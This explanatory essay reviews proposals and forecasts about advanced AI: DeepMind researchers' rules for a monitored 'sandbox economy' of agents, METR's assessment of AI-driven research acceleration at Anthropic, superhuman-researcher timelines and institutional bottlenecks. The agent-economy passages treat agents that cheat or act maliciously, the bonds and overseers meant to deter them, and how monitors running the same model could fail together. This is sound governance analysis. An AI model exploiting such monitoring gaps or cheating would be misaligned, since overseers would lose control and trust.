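Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose rules for such a system. They are concerned about "patchwork AGI", general ability that appears first in a network of limited agents with different skills. In their example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them and an orchestrator writes the report, which none of them could have produced alone. They expect cost to encourage such networks, because the most powerful model is too expensive to justify for most tasks.

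A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a network of agents has no release date. Adding a better orchestrator could suddenly make existing agents far more capable together. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do but no member can do alone, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

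*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes a market with strict rules, separated from the internet and the financial system by monitored gates. It calls this a "sandbox economy" and notes that such economies can also arise without anyone planning them. If the boundary lets everything through, the agents are taking part in the human economy.

In the planned version, every agent, including any created by another agent, has an identity that it can't forge and that is tied to a legal owner, so it can't start afresh under a new name. Before risky work, an agent deposits a bond, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. AI judges decide whether agents have fulfilled their contracts. "Circuit breakers" slow or stop trading when activity rises suspiciously, and a tiny tax on each interaction discourages floods of requests like the 2.4 million in Anthropic's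 job-queue experiment.

These market rules are one of four layers of defence. The others are minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring by people and software, and outside regulation, including legal liability and insurance.

How well a bond deters cheating depends on how often the overseer catches it. If cheating would earn an agent's owner $1,000 and the overseer catches one cheat in ten, the bond must exceed $9,000 to make cheating unprofitable. If the overseer catches half, the bond must exceed only $1,000.

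Tomašev and colleagues rely on the layers failing largely independently. Four independent layers that each miss one in ten dangerous acts would together miss one in 10,000. But if the agents, judges and monitors all run the same model, the layers could together miss nearly one in ten.

Another problem is that safety checks take time and money, so careless agents could win customers from careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. They still think a market could be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because overseers can regulate transactions more easily than a model's internal reasoning.

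General ability now seems less likely to appear first in a network of agents than it did in December 2025, when Tomašev and colleagues could point out that most models had time horizons below three hours on software tasks. A single agent can now finish about a week's work. The proposed rules would still be useful if each agent were general by itself, since many such agents would have to deal with one another.

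### How much faster is Anthropic?

Recent forecasts of automated research rely heavily on evidence from one company. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

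The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index of model capabilities, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Unreleased models also affect this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and progress otherwise continuing at its earlier pace.

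METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% guess.

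Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would take 10 times as much labour. Capabilities grow through both larger training runs and better methods, so if training runs grow no faster than before, methods must improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour must rise 4 to 9 times. She raises the estimate to 10 because the easy ideas would also run out sooner.

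Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She doubts Anthropic could have achieved such a speed-up by hiring any number of people, because ten people don't get ten times as much done as one.

Tadepalli objects that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers produce more ideas has good reason to buy more computing power to test them. If Anthropic increased research labour and computing power for experiments by the same factor, Greenblatt's formula would attribute 55% of the acceleration to labour. AI's share of the acceleration would then be 44% instead of 80%.

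Tadepalli's calculation assumes that each extra unit of computing power costs the same, which he concedes is probably false. If the cost rises steeply, Anthropic would have added less computing power, and AI would deserve more of the credit for progress. But even if his estimate is right, AI's help may have made the extra experiments possible, so its lower share of the credit doesn't mean that progress would have been almost as fast without it.

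METR expects acceleration to continue, assuming experiments don't become a bottleneck. That expectation would look wrong if Anthropic's agents did more and more of the work while its models improved at the same rate as before. A slowdown on the current index alone would be ambiguous, because there are fewer and fewer benchmark questions that models can't answer.

### A superhuman researcher in 2027?

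In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's report, the forecasting group AI Futures Project now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). By their definition, this is when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human team without AI. Previously, the group's most bullish forecaster gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

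The group combined several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the judgement of what is worth trying | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in researchers' productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in software research from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
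| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The close agreement is weaker support than it seems, since much of the input comes from the same company. If AI causes 80% of the extra speed in METR's figures, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even the most aggressive forecast Lifland and colleagues made in August gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. This could mean that automation is moving faster than their model predicted or that METR's estimate is too high. They mostly take the first view, but they haven't settled why their model was wrong.

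*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a forecast published in August, concentrated on when AI would automate coding. Research taste matters more for a superhuman researcher, and agents did poorly at it in the open-ended tests by Kirgis and colleagues. If agents kept getting better at coding in 2027 but still chose worse experiments than an average researcher, this would count strongly against the forecast. A deliberate slowdown would not count against it, because the forecast excludes that possibility.

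A superhuman AI researcher wouldn't do everything an organisation does, since human executives could still choose the goals, buy the chips and answer to customers. AI that could automate all white-collar work would cover much more of what an organisation does. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that such AI will arrive before 2028.

Others have given somewhat later dates. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI research with no human involvement was more than 60% likely by the end of 2028.

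### Institutions that change slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on the same day as the AI Futures Project's update. Like the AI Futures Project, they expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how soon that transformation happens.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They don't treat this as a permanent barrier, and ask whether simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators could work differently. But somebody has to make those changes, and running more agents in a data centre won't bring them about.

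Tomašev and colleagues give another reason for delay. When businesses adopted electricity and computers, they first had to reorganise, which lowered measured productivity before it rose. Networks of agents will stay small if agents remain awkward to fit into existing firms, but adoption could be very rapid if common standards make this easy.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that we can infer much about automated research from progress on easily checked tasks. They see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones, and plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research regularly with newer models. Their doubts about research would be undermined if experts began to accept the agents' papers consistently, but their view of institutions could still be right, since a laboratory might automate its research in 2027 while hospitals changed very little.

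Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to be a bottleneck, and evidence against this view would have to come from outside the laboratories. If companies handed whole departments to agents within months, or regulators approved new drugs in a fraction of the usual time, the view would overstate the bottleneck. Slow change would support it only if capable agents were already available, because otherwise the agents' own limitations could be causing the delay.
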